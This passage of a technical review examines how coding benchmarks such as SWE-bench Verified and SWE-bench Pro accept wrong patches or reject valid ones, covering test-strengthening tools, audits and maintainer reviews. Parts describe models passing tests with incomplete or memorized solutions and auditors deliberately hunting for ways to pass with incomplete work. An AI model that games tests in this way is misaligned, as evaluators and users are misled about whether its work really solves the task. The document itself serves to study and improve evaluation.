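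If all the undecided patches were wrong too, the total would be about 31%. *SWE-ABS* (2026), which strengthens the tests by a different method, reports that one in five patches is wrong. Both ends of the 12% to 31% range leave out wrong patches that passed all the existing tests and for which PatchDiff found no difference.

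## SWE-ABS and STING: finding gaps by writing wrong patches

Wang and colleagues used PatchDiff to count wrong patches that SWE-bench accepts, but they did not strengthen the benchmark's test suites. *UTBoost* was an early attempt to do that, in 2025. It gives GPT-4o the issue, the existing tests and an outline of the project's files. The model picks the files, then the functions, then the lines where new tests belong, and writes them there. UTBoost runs these tests on the gold patch and on patches that AI systems have submitted. If the results differ, two researchers read the tests and patches and decide whether the original suite was too weak.

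One gap was in a task from the plotting library Seaborn. The task required `PolyFit`, which fits a curve to x and y values, to handle missing data. The original test had missing values in both x and y. A patch by IBM's SWE-1.0 system removes missing values from x and y separately and raises an error if the two lists then differ in length. UTBoost added a test with missing data only in x, which triggers the error.

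UTBoost found test gaps in 26 Verified tasks. The original tests had accepted 584 patches for these tasks, and the new tests rejected 92 of them (15.7%). The paper's headline figure of 345 wrong patches is larger partly because it also covers Lite, another subset of SWE-bench, and partly because it includes patches accepted through a fault in SWE-bench's log reader, which sometimes treated a line of description as a test name. Like the uncalled assertions that Farrag found, this was a fault in the test infrastructure. Correcting it exposed 79 wrongly accepted patches on Verified.

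UTBoost can detect a gap only if a system has already submitted a patch that exposes it. SWE-ABS, which Boxi Yu helped build after leading UTBoost, generates its own wrong patches.

### How SWE-ABS builds its tests

*SWE-ABS* (March 2026) uses "coverage gap" only for code that no test executes. It calls a failure to check behaviour properly a "semantic blind spot", which also counts as a coverage gap in the wider sense used here. The method deals with unexecuted code first, and GPT-5 writes the tests and patches:

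1. **Generate tests.** The model receives the issue, the gold patch and the developers' tests. It writes further tests, including unusual cases, and adjusts them until the gold patch passes.
2. **Remove dependence on the gold patch.** The model looks through its tests for exact error messages, orderings that the issue doesn't require and other details of the gold patch, and loosens them.
3. **Find the relevant code.** Starting from the lines that the gold patch changed, a program traces variables back to the lines that set them and forward to the lines that use them. It stays within the same function or class.
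4. **Cover that code.** The model adds tests for relevant lines that no test has executed.
5. **Write wrong patches.** The model alters the gold patch so that the program misbehaves but still passes the original tests. It must explain why the result is wrong and why the tests miss it. SWE-ABS generates at most two such patches per task.
6. **Filter them by vote.** Three language models judge whether each altered patch concerns the issue and whether it behaves exactly like the gold patch. The majority decides.
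7. **Adjust the tests.** If a wrong patch passes the tests written so far, the model adds one that rejects it and accepts the gold patch. If an equivalent patch fails, the model relaxes the test responsible.

One useful wrong patch comes from a task in the astronomy library Astropy. The library reads a data format in which `NO` marks a missing value, and the task was to make it ignore case. The gold patch checks `v.upper() == "NO"`. The model's wrong patch checks `v == "NO" or v == "no"`, which passes because the tests use only those two spellings, but it doesn't recognize `No`.

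The vote is necessary because the model's patches do not always match its descriptions of them. For a Matplotlib task, the description was of a patch that broke the handling of grid lines, but the actual patch only left out a comment. The researchers checked by hand whether each of 100 altered patches was equivalent to the gold patch, and they agreed with the vote on 98.

### What the new tests rejected

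The researchers ran the new tests on 11,041 accepted patches from the 30 highest-ranked systems on SWE-bench Verified. The tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.8%). In 251 of the 500 tasks (50.2%), they rejected at least one patch that had passed. The paper calls these tasks "strengthened".

The average score fell by 14.56 percentage points. The top system, the coding agent TRAE with the model Doubao-Seed-Code, fell from 78.80% to 62.20% and from first place to fifth. The system live-SWE-agent, running on Gemini 3 Pro, moved up to first with 65.40%. All 30 systems changed rank, but a change in rank can reflect a small difference in score, since one task is worth only 0.2 points and several systems had started with equal scores.

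The researchers also measured how much each stage contributed:

| Tests used | Tasks strengthened | Average fall in score |
|---|---|---|
| First generated tests | 190 | 10.34 points |
| With tests for unexecuted code | 198 | 11.30 points |
| With tests against wrong patches | 251 | 14.56 points |

Targeting unexecuted code added only 8 tasks, while writing wrong patches added 53. (The paper's text gives 44, but its table and the conference slides for *SWE-ABS* both give 53.) But about 70% of the fall in scores came from the first generated tests. Apparently, a capable model with the gold patch and a prompt to test unusual cases could easily find much of the gap in SWE-bench.

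SWE-ABS did at least as well on SWE-bench Pro, which has harder tasks in several programming languages. It strengthened 97 of 150 sampled tasks (64.7%), and the average score fell by 16.46 points. The researchers conclude that harder tasks don't necessarily come with better tests. That seems right, but the Pro percentage is not quite comparable with the Verified one, which covers all 500 tasks. The Pro sample included only tasks for which at least one system had an accepted patch, and a task without one can't count as strengthened.

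Two researchers classified 100 rejected patches to see what kinds of mistake the tests had caught. They found faulty logic in 47, incomplete fixes in 35, wrong data types in 7, mishandled boundary cases in 6 and other mistakes in 5. The categories are evidently hard to tell apart. The conference slides give a different breakdown, with 46 logic errors, 29 incomplete fixes, 13 type errors and 12 boundary errors, and report a kappa of 0.67, where 1 would mean perfect agreement between annotators.

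Some of the mistakes are hard to dispute. One patch for Sphinx, a documentation generator, changed how Sphinx prints Python expressions, so that `A[()]` became `A[]`, which is not valid Python. The original tests covered ordinary lists of indices but not an empty one.

### When the new tests are too strict

Despite the second step, a manual inspection of all 500 tasks found 53 whose new tests still enforced details of the gold patch. In one task, the testing tool pytest crashed when it tried to display binary data. The developers fixed this with a function that shortens long values, and they set its limit to 42 characters. The issue did not ask for this limit, and the function's default is 240, but a generated test required the output to fit in 42 characters. The test would have rejected a correct repair that used the default.

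The researchers corrected these tests before computing their main results. Of the 500 tasks, 53 (10.6%) had an over-strict test. The researchers call this a false-negative rate, but it doesn't measure how many valid patches the tests rejected, before or after the corrections.

The paper also gives a more cautious result that excludes the 53 tasks whose tests needed correction by hand. Without them, the rejections fall from 2,184 to 1,683, or 15.2% of all the accepted patches. Most of the 501 excluded rejections, nearly a quarter of the total, may well be right, but they depend on the researchers having found every unjustified assertion.

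### The Django password

The main example in *SWE-ABS* shows how hard it can be to tell whether an assertion is justified. In the task django-10973, the web framework Django starts a command-line program for working with a PostgreSQL database. According to the paper's paraphrase of the issue, Django should start this program with Python's `subprocess.run` and pass the database password in `PGPASSWORD`, an environment variable (a named piece of text that a program receives when it starts).

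The gold patch includes these lines:

```python
if passwd:
    subprocess_env['PGPASSWORD'] = str(passwd)
```

Here `str` converts the password to a string, Python's type for text. Twenty-five of the accepted patches leave out the conversion:

```python
if passwd:
    env['PGPASSWORD'] = passwd
```

The original test uses the password `secret`, which is already a string, so both versions pass. The new test uses an integer, and the 25 patches fail because `subprocess.run` accepts only strings in environment variables.

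The case for rejecting them is that a patch that switches to `PGPASSWORD` should follow that variable's rules. Someone could easily write an all-digit password in a settings file without quotation marks, and the program would then stop with an error. The developers evidently thought the conversion was worth including.

But the paraphrased issue does not mention passwords of other types. It requires a particular way of passing the password, and all 25 patches appear to provide it. If Django's users may supply only strings, an integer is not a valid input and the test is unfair. EvalPlus avoids this problem with contracts, which GitHub issues don't have.

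Running the old program with an integer password would help show whether the 25 patches violate the specification. If the password worked, the patches broke existing behaviour that users could rely on, which is part of a repository task's specification. If it failed, the gold patch added a convenience that the issue hadn't requested. The paper doesn't report this check. On the evidence it gives, the requirement comes from the gold patch, so these patches are undecided, like the Matplotlib case in Wang and colleagues' study. They are only about 1% of the 2,184 rejections, but the same doubt could apply to others.

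### STING and variants of the gold patch

STING, from April 2026, also uses altered versions of the gold patch to find gaps. *Are Benchmark Tests Strong Enough?* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which the current version of the paper renames PROBE. Unlike SWE-ABS, which generates tests first and then uses wrong patches to improve them, STING starts with the wrong patches and writes tests only for the gaps they reveal.

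STING makes the altered patches, or variants, in two ways. A program applies 32 kinds of small mechanical change, such as reversing a condition or skipping a loop, with ten attempts at each. GPT-5-mini then writes ten more variants that resemble mistakes a developer might plausibly make. STING filters out variants that seem equivalent to the gold patch and runs the original tests on the rest. When a variant passes, the model works out how that variant differs from the gold patch and writes tests to expose the difference.

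STING keeps a new test only if the gold patch passes it, at least one surviving variant fails it, and rewritten copies of the gold patch also pass it. The copies behave the same way as the gold patch but have, for example, different variable names or a `while` loop instead of a `for` loop. A language model also screens out tests that seem tied to the gold patch. Together, the copies and the screening removed 302 of 1,316 tests.

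The rewritten copies catch tests that depend on how the gold patch is written, but not tests that depend on behaviour nobody asked for. Every copy of the pytest patch would still shorten its output to 42 characters, and every copy of the Django patch would still convert the password. Only the language model's screening could remove tests for those details.

At least one variant survived the original tests in 385 of the 500 tasks (77%). The model's variants survived in 380 tasks, while mechanical changes survived in only 50. The 77% may overestimate the share of tasks with test gaps, because some survivors could be equivalent to the gold patch. For 211 tasks (42%), STING produced a test that passed all its checks, which is firmer evidence of a gap.

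Li and colleagues examined 77 of the tasks with survivors to see why the tests had missed them:

| Weakness in the original tests | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Too few kinds of input | 43 |
| A path through the changed code left untested | 15 |
| Assertions too loose | 13 |
| Surroundings of the program too simple | 6 |

The Django password task is one of the six. Its test replaces the database program with a stand-in that always succeeds, and `PGPASSWORD` is never set when the test begins. A variant therefore passed even though it skipped error checking and failed when the variable was already set.

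### The Django URL example

Another Django task, django-11276, shows that a patch can make the change requested in an issue and still be wrong. Django's `escape()` function replaces characters that have a special meaning in web pages with codes. The requested change is to the format of those codes. An apostrophe, for instance, can be written as `&#39;` or `&#x27;`. A second function, `urlize()`, turns web addresses in text into links and has to convert the codes back before it processes an address.

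The gold patch updates both functions. A patch by TRAE updates only `escape()`, so `urlize()` still expects the old format. The original tests check only the output of `escape()`, so both patches pass.

STING altered the code in `urlize()` and the original tests still passed, so they did not check this part of the function's behaviour. It then generated a test that sends text through `escape()` and then `urlize()` and checks the resulting link. TRAE's patch fails this test, which the gold patch passes.

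The case against this patch is much stronger than the one against the 25 password patches. The two functions used the same format until TRAE's patch broke that consistency, which is a regression whether or not the issue mentions `urlize()`.

Li and colleagues ran their tests on the accepted patches of ten leading systems. The tests rejected 329 of these patches, about 8.5%, which lowered the systems' scores by 4.2 to 9.0 percentage points. When the researchers generated the tests twice more, the new sets rejected 312 and 353 patches, so the result doesn't depend much on chance. They read 66 of the rejected patches and report that all were invalid, although they mention one ambiguous case elsewhere in the paper.

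They also ran UTBoost on the same patches with the same language model. It rejected 129 patches, only 14 of which STING had also rejected. If all these rejections were right, the two methods together found 444 wrong patches, about 11.5% of the total, and each missed many that the other caught. But the researchers read only a sample of STING's own rejections, so some of UTBoost's could be mistaken.

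### Judging tests against many patches

A task qualifies for SWE-bench if its tests fail on the buggy program and pass with the gold patch. *SWEPATCHTEST* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) measures how little this condition guarantees. Its benchmark has coding agents write tests for 619 issues and runs those tests on 82,579 patches from other attempts at the same issues. On average, each issue has about 45 patches labelled correct and 89 labelled incorrect.

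The best agent used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. For 59.29% of the issues, its tests failed on the buggy program and passed with the gold patch, which is SWE-bench's own condition. They also accepted every correct patch and rejected every incorrect one for only 9.21% of the issues, less than a sixth of those where they met that condition.

A large part of the problem was that the tests were too strict. They rejected 88.57% of the incorrect patches but accepted only 50.20% of the correct ones. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 was more balanced, rejecting 74.12% of the incorrect patches and accepting 76.47% of the correct ones, but it judged every patch correctly for only 5.49% of the issues.

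These results probably exaggerate how bad such tests are in general, because the researchers removed issues that test-writing agents found easy and counted an issue as failed if even one patch was misjudged. The labels come from the benchmarks' official tests, and some remain doubtful even though a language model and human reviewers screened out issues with weak official tests.

One of them concerns Caddy, a web server with a `default_bind` setting for the addresses it listens on. Unlike the official tests, GPT-5.6 Sol's tests did not check the order of the addresses, so they accepted a patch labelled incorrect. They also required an error when the setting was empty, so they rejected a patch labelled correct. According to Lu and colleagues, the issue specifies neither behaviour.

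It would be useful to know how often the tests from SWE-ABS and STING reject valid patches, measured on a large collection written independently of the gold patch. SWEPatchTest's labels alone can't show this, because a patch that the official tests wrongly accept is labeled "correct", and a stronger test that rejects it appears to be wrong.

### Whether coverage or mutation scores reveal weak suites

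SWE-ABS costs about $2.50 per task. Strengthening only the test suites with low code coverage or mutation scores would cost less, but this works only if those measures predict how well a suite detects real faults.

Inozemtseva and Holmes found in 2014 that the relationship between code coverage and mutation score largely disappeared when they compared suites with the same number of tests. Papadakis and colleagues found much the same for the relationship between mutation score and the detection of real bugs. Larger suites tend to execute more code and catch more faults, so coverage can appear to predict fault detection when it mostly reflects suite size.

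In July 2026, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen repeated these studies with tests written by language models (*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*). Eleven models, two of them in two modes, wrote over 100,000 tests for 318 Java methods from Defects4J. A suite detected a bug if at least one of its tests failed on the buggy method and passed on the fixed one. The table gives the correlations with the share of bugs detected. A correlation of 1 would be perfect, and Zhao, Zhou and Cohen call anything below 0.4 weak.

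| Comparison | Branch coverage | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|
| Between models | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Between models, ten tests per suite | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Between models, three tests per suite | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Within one model | Weak | Weak |
| Tests written from buggy code | Weak | Not applicable |

Models whose tests reached more branches or killed more mutants also detected more bugs, even when the suites were the same size. This result differs from the original finding, though it is based on only 13 data points. Zhao and colleagues attribute part of the difference to how the earlier researchers built their suites. Those researchers drew tests at random from a whole project, so a larger suite reached more of the program. In the new study, each suite tests one method.

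Among test suites written by the same model, the relationship was weak. A benchmark designer can therefore use coverage or mutation scores to choose which model should write the tests, but the scores are little help in identifying which of that model's suites have gaps. The original finding still holds for tests written by people, which make up most of the tests in SWE-bench.

A Defects4J example explains the last row of the table. The method should treat two pieces of text as equal if they have the same characters, even when Java stores them as different types, but the buggy version returned false when the types differed. A model that saw the buggy code wrote a test requiring false, so the test ran the faulty code and passed. SWE-ABS and STING largely avoid this problem because they write their tests from the gold patch.

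The SWE-ABS and STING results also suggest that executing more code closes only some of the gaps. In SWE-ABS, tests for unexecuted lines strengthened few additional tasks. STING's tests raised average line coverage of the changed functions from 40.8% to 51.6%, but they also contained more than twice as many assertions as the developers' tests. Higher coverage alone would not have caught the Django password patches, because the original test already executed the faulty line.

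### Why the estimates differ

Studies of SWE-bench now give quite different figures for how many accepted patches are wrong:

| Study | Accepted patches examined | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleithan and colleagues | 251 by SWE-agent with GPT-4 | Passes that readers attributed to weak tests | 31.1% (24.7% after reclassification) |
| Wang and colleagues | 877 by three systems | Clear errors, estimated from a sample | 11.0% |
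| *UTBoost* | 584 for 26 tasks | Failures on new tests | 15.7% |
| *SWE-ABS* | 11,041 by 30 systems | Failures on new tests | 19.8% |
| Li and colleagues | About 3,850 by ten systems | Failures on new tests | 8.5% |

Some of the differences come from the choice of patches. Aleithan and colleagues studied an older model on the full SWE-bench, before OpenAI screened it. UTBoost's percentage covers only tasks in which it had found a gap, so the share across all tasks must be lower. When SWE-ABS ran UTBoost's tests on its 30 newer systems, the tests rejected only 105 of the 11,041 patches, about 1%.

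SWE-ABS rejected many more patches than STING, even from the same systems. Seven systems appear in both studies with the same starting scores, and their scores fell by an average of 14.8 percentage points with the SWE-ABS tests and 7.3 with STING's. SWE-ABS used a stronger model and did not require every test to reject a surviving wrong patch, so it probably tested a wider range of behaviour. It may also have kept more unjustified assertions. Finding out how much each explanation contributes would require a careful reading of the patches that only SWE-ABS rejected.

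The studies also judge correctness by different standards. Wang and colleagues left most of their sampled patches undecided because the issue did not settle whether they were correct. SWE-ABS counts any patch that fails its corrected tests as wrong, including the 25 in the password task. Li and colleagues use the gold patch as their main standard and found almost no doubtful cases among the 66 rejections they read. They also cite Wang and colleagues as finding 29.6% of patches "behaviorally incorrect", but that figure is the share of patches for which PatchDiff found any difference from the gold patch.

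For leading systems on SWE-bench Verified, the true share seems most likely to be between one in ten and one in five. STING's 8.5% is probably too low, since it added tests to only 211 tasks and UTBoost found many patches that STING had missed. The 19.8% from SWE-ABS could be too high if many of its rejections resemble the password case, or too low if its tests still miss many wrong patches.

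## SWE-bench Pro: what human and agent reviewers found

UTBoost, SWE-ABS and STING find coverage gaps by running new tests on patches. People and AI agents have also looked for gaps in SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, by comparing tasks' tests with their descriptions. They disagree about how often the tests are too weak.

### What SWE-bench Pro changed

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 tasks from 41 projects in several programming languages. It excludes very small changes, and the average reference solution changes 107 lines across four files. Of the tasks, 731 are public and the rest are private, including 276 from startups' code.

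As in SWE-bench, the tests are those that the developers added or edited when they made the change. Deng and colleagues added to the task description a list of requirements and the names of any functions and classes that the tests use. For example, a task from Open Library, a catalogue of books, specifies the web address that the program must use and a function called `stage_from_google_books`, both of which a model would be unlikely to guess.

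These additions are meant to stop the tests from rejecting valid solutions. GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the public tasks with them and 8.4% without, while Claude Opus 4.1 solved 22.7% with them and 8.2% without. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to wrong rejections, though some of it could reflect a harder task, since the models had less information about what to build.

Human reviewers also read the tests for each new feature or fix and dropped those that were too broad or irrelevant to the description. Like the screening of SWE-bench Verified, this dealt with overly strict tests. Dropping tests can't fix a coverage gap and may create one. The longer descriptions can also create gaps, because every listed requirement becomes part of the specification whether or not a test checks it.

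OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) reports that scores on the public part rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Better models account for only part of the rise. The 23.3% matches Deng and colleagues' result for GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort with a $2 spending limit per attempt. At high effort, GPT-5 scored 25.9% under the same limit but 41.8% in the main results, which mention no spending limit.

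### The 59.4% in OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and began recommending SWE-bench Pro. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) attributes the decision to the models' exposure to the tasks in training and to an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each audited task, and another team checked every problem they reported.

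The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. The task counts below are calculated from OpenAI's percentages:

| Fault | Share of audited tasks | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests enforce details of one particular solution | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check functionality missing from the description | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

OpenAI's 59.4% is the share of audited tasks with faults that cause correct solutions to be rejected, not the share of tests that miss bugs. Those 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. The audit left out the 362 tasks that o3 solved consistently, where coverage gaps were most likely because weak tests make a task easier to pass.

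One of the faulty tasks comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The task is to include type hints in diagrams of a program. The developers' solution happened to introduce a function called `get_annotation`, and their test file imports it by name. A solution without a function of that name fails before any test examines the diagrams.

The other main fault is that tests check for fixes the task description doesn't mention, as in one SymPy task. The developers' pull request resolved three issues with a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic, and the tests cover all three, but the description covers only one, a missing root of zero. Models often fixed that issue correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

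Tests that require unstated details can reward memorization. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't explicitly request. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

### An audit of 100 random tasks

The day after OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, an independent reviewer published an audit of 100 of its tasks, chosen at random and examined with help from Claude. The most common fault was overly lenient tests, many of which barely checked the requested feature.

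In a task from the forum software NodeBB, users should be able to register with an invitation token and no email address. Both relevant tests supply an email address anyway, so a program that still requires one can pass. The developers had only edited existing tests to fit a changed function signature (the list of inputs a function accepts) instead of writing a new test for the feature.

A task can meet SWE-bench's entry condition even if its tests don't check its main requirement. The edited test fails on the old code because the old function has a different signature, and it passes on the new code because the signatures match. Neither result depends on whether anyone can register without an email address.

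The audit also found many requirements lists that went well beyond what the tests check. In a task from the email service Tutanota, for example, the tests check the core feature but not the extra implementation details in the list. Deng and colleagues intended the requirements to reflect the tests, so a list that goes further creates coverage gaps that the original issue didn't have.

In a task from Flipt, a service for switching software features on and off, the tests are wrong. The developers had mistakenly made the operator "is not one of" behave like "is one of". One test requires a program to answer "false" when checking whether 3 is not one of 5, 3.14159 and 4. The developers later corrected the operator, but the benchmark uses the earlier tests, so a correct program fails and one with the original bug passes.

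### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro

In July 2026, OpenAI published its own audit of the 731 public tasks and withdrew its recommendation. The audit had three parts:

1. An automated filter examined the task instructions, the tests, models' attempts and the records of their failures. It flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken.
2. AI agents investigated each flagged task several times. They could read the project's code, run its tests and study the models' attempts. A researcher then read their summaries and made the final judgement.
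3. Five experienced software engineers also reviewed each flagged task. They formed their own view from the description, the tests and the gold patch before looking at the automated analysis.

| Review | Tasks judged broken | Share of the 731 | Share with low-coverage tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents and a researcher | 200 | 27.4% | 4.1% |
| Five engineers per task | 249 | 34.1% | 9.4% |

OpenAI sorted the faults into four categories, only one of which is mainly about wrong acceptance:

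| Category | What is wrong | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests enforce implementation details that the prompt doesn't specify | Wrong rejection |
| Underspecified prompt | The tests enforce a requirement that the prompt omits and a model couldn't reasonably infer | Wrong rejection |
| Low-coverage tests | The tests don't fully check the requested feature, so an incomplete fix can pass | Wrong acceptance |
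| Misleading prompt | The prompt points to the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests | Wrong rejection |

The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a misleading prompt from the Open Library project. The prompt called for a single space where the hidden test required two, so a model that followed the prompt would fail.

A model can still pass a "broken" task. With a score of 80.3%, the model failed 144 tasks. The agents counted 200 broken tasks, of which about 30 have low-coverage tests. In the other 170 or so, the tests usually reject correct solutions. Even if all 144 failures were among those tasks, the model passed at least about 26 of them. It may have guessed what the tests required, worked it out from nearby code or remembered the project's solution.

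The engineers and the agents often disagreed about what was wrong with a task. Their fault categories overlapped in 74% of cases, and the engineers were more likely to report several faults. The largest difference was over low-coverage tests, which the engineers chose as the main fault in about 69 tasks and the agents in 30. OpenAI concludes that the agents were conservative and missed additional faults.

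That is plausible, but the engineers may also have been too ready to find fault. They reviewed only tasks that the filter had flagged, and "not broken" was not the most common verdict on any of the 286. Including some unflagged tasks would have shown how often the engineers called a sound task broken and how many broken tasks the filter had missed among the other 445.

### Why the two audits disagree

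The independent audit found that lenient tests were the most common fault, whereas OpenAI found them in less than a tenth of the benchmark. The way OpenAI chose its tasks could explain part of this difference. When a test wrongly rejects a patch, reviewers can investigate the failure, and the error message often identifies the faulty assertion, but an incomplete patch that passes gives the same test result as a correct one.

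*From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports a similar experience with a different set of coding tasks. Of the 28 faults it found in the programs that judged the models' work, 24 caused wrong rejections and only 2 caused wrong acceptances. In all but one case, the researchers had first blamed the model. People who investigate apparent model failures will naturally find more tests that are too strict than too lenient, although overly strict tests may also have been more common in that project.

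However, lenient tests are not always the most common fault found in random samples. According to VentureBeat, the company Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, ran ten model configurations three times on each, and had a language model judge the patches. The benchmark's tests accepted wrong patches 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. A second independent reviewer, who examined the whole benchmark, judged 15% to 24% of its tasks unsolvable because of ambiguities or narrow tests. So OpenAI's filter did not create the problem of strict tests, though it may have made lenient tests look rarer than they are.

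The audits also counted different things. Datacurve counted patches that the tests graded incorrectly, so a gap affects that count only if a model writes a faulty patch that passes because of it. An auditor who reads the tests can count a gap even if no model has written such a patch.

Two results for DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, show how widely these counts can differ. Datacurve's judge found that the benchmark's tests accepted wrong patches only 0.3% of the time. *Veritas* (2026) describes an AI auditor that deliberately looked for ways to pass with incomplete work. In 36 of 106 DeepSWE tasks, the official checks gave full marks to the gold patch with one block of changes removed. The auditor confirmed this by running each of these patches against the real checks, though some of the removed blocks may not have been necessary for the task.

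Reviewers' findings also depend on what they count as part of the specification. A reviewer who compares every item in SWE-bench Pro's requirements lists with the tests will find many unchecked items. OpenAI's narrower category covers only tests that don't fully check the requested feature.

The share of tasks with coverage gaps is probably higher than OpenAI's 9.4%. The SWE-ABS tests rejected at least one accepted patch in about two-thirds of the sampled SWE-bench Pro tasks. Applying OpenAI's review rules to a random sample of the 445 unflagged tasks would show how much of the difference came from the filter.

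### Requiring evidence from the reviewers

Reviewers can be wrong when they judge a test too strict or too lenient, and agents can produce thousands of these judgments. One safeguard is to require a program that demonstrates the fault, either a correct one that fails the test or an incorrect one that passes it.

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) applies this rule to 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection used to train coding models. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each checked every assertion for the requested change against the task description. They could see the gold patch and the relevant code but not how often models passed the task, so pass rates couldn't influence which tests they flagged as too strict. If either model thought an assertion might reject a correct patch, the audit recorded an error only if the tests rejected an actual alternative fix.

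Running the program shows only whether it passes. Deciding whether the alternative fix is a reasonable reading of the task still takes judgement, and in this audit the models made that judgement themselves. The audit also cleared every assertion that neither model had flagged without running anything to check it, so it missed any fault that both models overlooked.

Only 184 of 588 attempts to repair the faulty tasks succeeded. The researchers added missing requirements to the descriptions, much as Deng and colleagues had done. They counted a repair as successful only if two models agreed that it didn't give away the solution and the task then passed the whole audit again.

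The auditor also needs testing. *Veritas* ran its auditor on one set of checks that its researchers had written to be correct and on another with a deliberate defect. This control, which OpenAI's engineers did not have, shows whether an auditor finds a known fault and whether it reports faults that aren't there.

### What maintainers thought of passing patches

In March 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined patches rather than the tests themselves. It had four project maintainers review 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nearly all the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers work on scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified.

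The maintainers decided whether they would merge each patch or request changes, and gave their main reason. They did not know whether a person or a model had written it. The patches included 47 of the original human ones, which the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these.

METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's merge rate by 0.68. A model whose patches the maintainers would merge on 34% of tasks therefore gets an adjusted rate of 50%. On average, the models' test scores were 34.9 percentage points above their merge rates before the adjustment and 24.2 points above after it.

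These two differences imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and that maintainers would have merged their patches on about 23%, or 33% after adjusting for the maintainers' strictness. With that adjustment, about four in ten passing patches would not have been merged, which METR rounds to "roughly half".

That isn't the rate of wrong acceptance, because the maintainers could reject a patch for any of these reasons:

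- **Core functionality.** The patch doesn't resolve the issue, or it has bugs.
- **Breaking other code.** The patch resolves the issue but damages something else.
- **Code quality.** The patch is verbose, for example, or ignores the project's conventions.

The first two reasons mean that the program violates its specification, as it does with an incomplete fix or a regression. A patch rejected for code quality may do everything the task requires, in which case even a better test of its behaviour would not catch it. The mix of reasons changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers found more functional faults in its passing patches. Claude Opus 4 had more patches whose only problem was code quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. GPT-5's code quality was much worse than that of the Anthropic models.

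An earlier METR study, from August 2025, found that on 18 tasks from two large projects, agents often wrote functionally correct code that was not ready to merge, with inadequate tests, poor formatting or other quality problems (METR, 2025). METR's own staff reviewed the patches in that study, and the human solutions averaged over 500 lines, compared with about 17 in the study with maintainers.

The maintainers had to judge the patches without running the projects' usual automated checks, and Ye and colleagues found that reading alone can miss faults. The models also had only one attempt, without the chance to respond to comments that human contributors normally get. METR therefore doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches.

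METR also checked whether the tests had rejected valid patches. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. This does not necessarily contradict OpenAI's finding that at least 82 tasks in SWE-bench Verified have serious faults. An overly strict test goes unnoticed if the patch is wrong anyway, and with only 27 issues reviewed, the true share of issues with wrongly rejected patches could be nearly one in five.

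### Turning a maintainer's judgement into a benchmark

Asking maintainers to read every patch is too slow for routine evaluation. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, had maintainers write down their standards in advance for a program to apply. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting benchmark of 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. Maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task.

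FrontierCode grades a patch in several ways:

| Question | How FrontierCode checks it |
|---|---|
| Does the patch solve the problem? | It runs hidden tests |
| Does the project still build and work? | It runs the project's own commands |
| Are the model's own tests useful? | It runs them on the original code, where they must fail |
| Does the patch change only what it needs to? | It checks which files changed and by how much |
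| Is the code well written? | A language model grades it against written criteria |

Some criteria are "blockers", which a maintainer would insist on before merging. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score depends on how many of the other criteria it meets and their weights.

For tasks with many valid solutions, a language model can adapt the hidden tests to the patch, for instance by changing the function names they expect. This would have helped with the pylint task, where valid solutions failed because they had no function called `get_annotation`. But a careless adaptation could also remove a legitimate check.

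Requiring the model's own tests to fail on the original code does not ensure that they check the new feature, as the NodeBB tests show. The same requirement is half of SWE-bench's entry condition.

The most useful step against coverage gaps comes before any model attempts the task. The task's author tries to pass with a wrong or incomplete solution, as a lazy or hostile programmer might, and also writes a valid solution that differs from the reference to check whether the criteria wrongly reject it. Devin searches for further ways to cheat. Siddeeq and colleagues audited their Python tasks in much the same way.

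In the summary of *Introducing FrontierCode*, Cognition reports an 81% lower false positive rate than SWE-bench Pro, but in the body it reports 81% fewer misclassification errors, which include both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections. The second claim could be true with little or no reduction in wrong acceptances if most of the improvement came from looser tests.

One task shows what the criteria can catch that tests of behaviour can't. A C++ project needed a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`, to print every warning message. For messages longer than one line, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote code like this:

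```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "First line of the warning\n";
std::cerr << "Second line of the warning\n";
```

The second line bypasses the new function and writes directly to the error output. `LOG_WARNING()` currently writes to the same place, so the user sees the right text. If a developer later redirects warnings to a file, only the first line of each message will go there. Failing this criterion is a blocker, so the patch scores zero.

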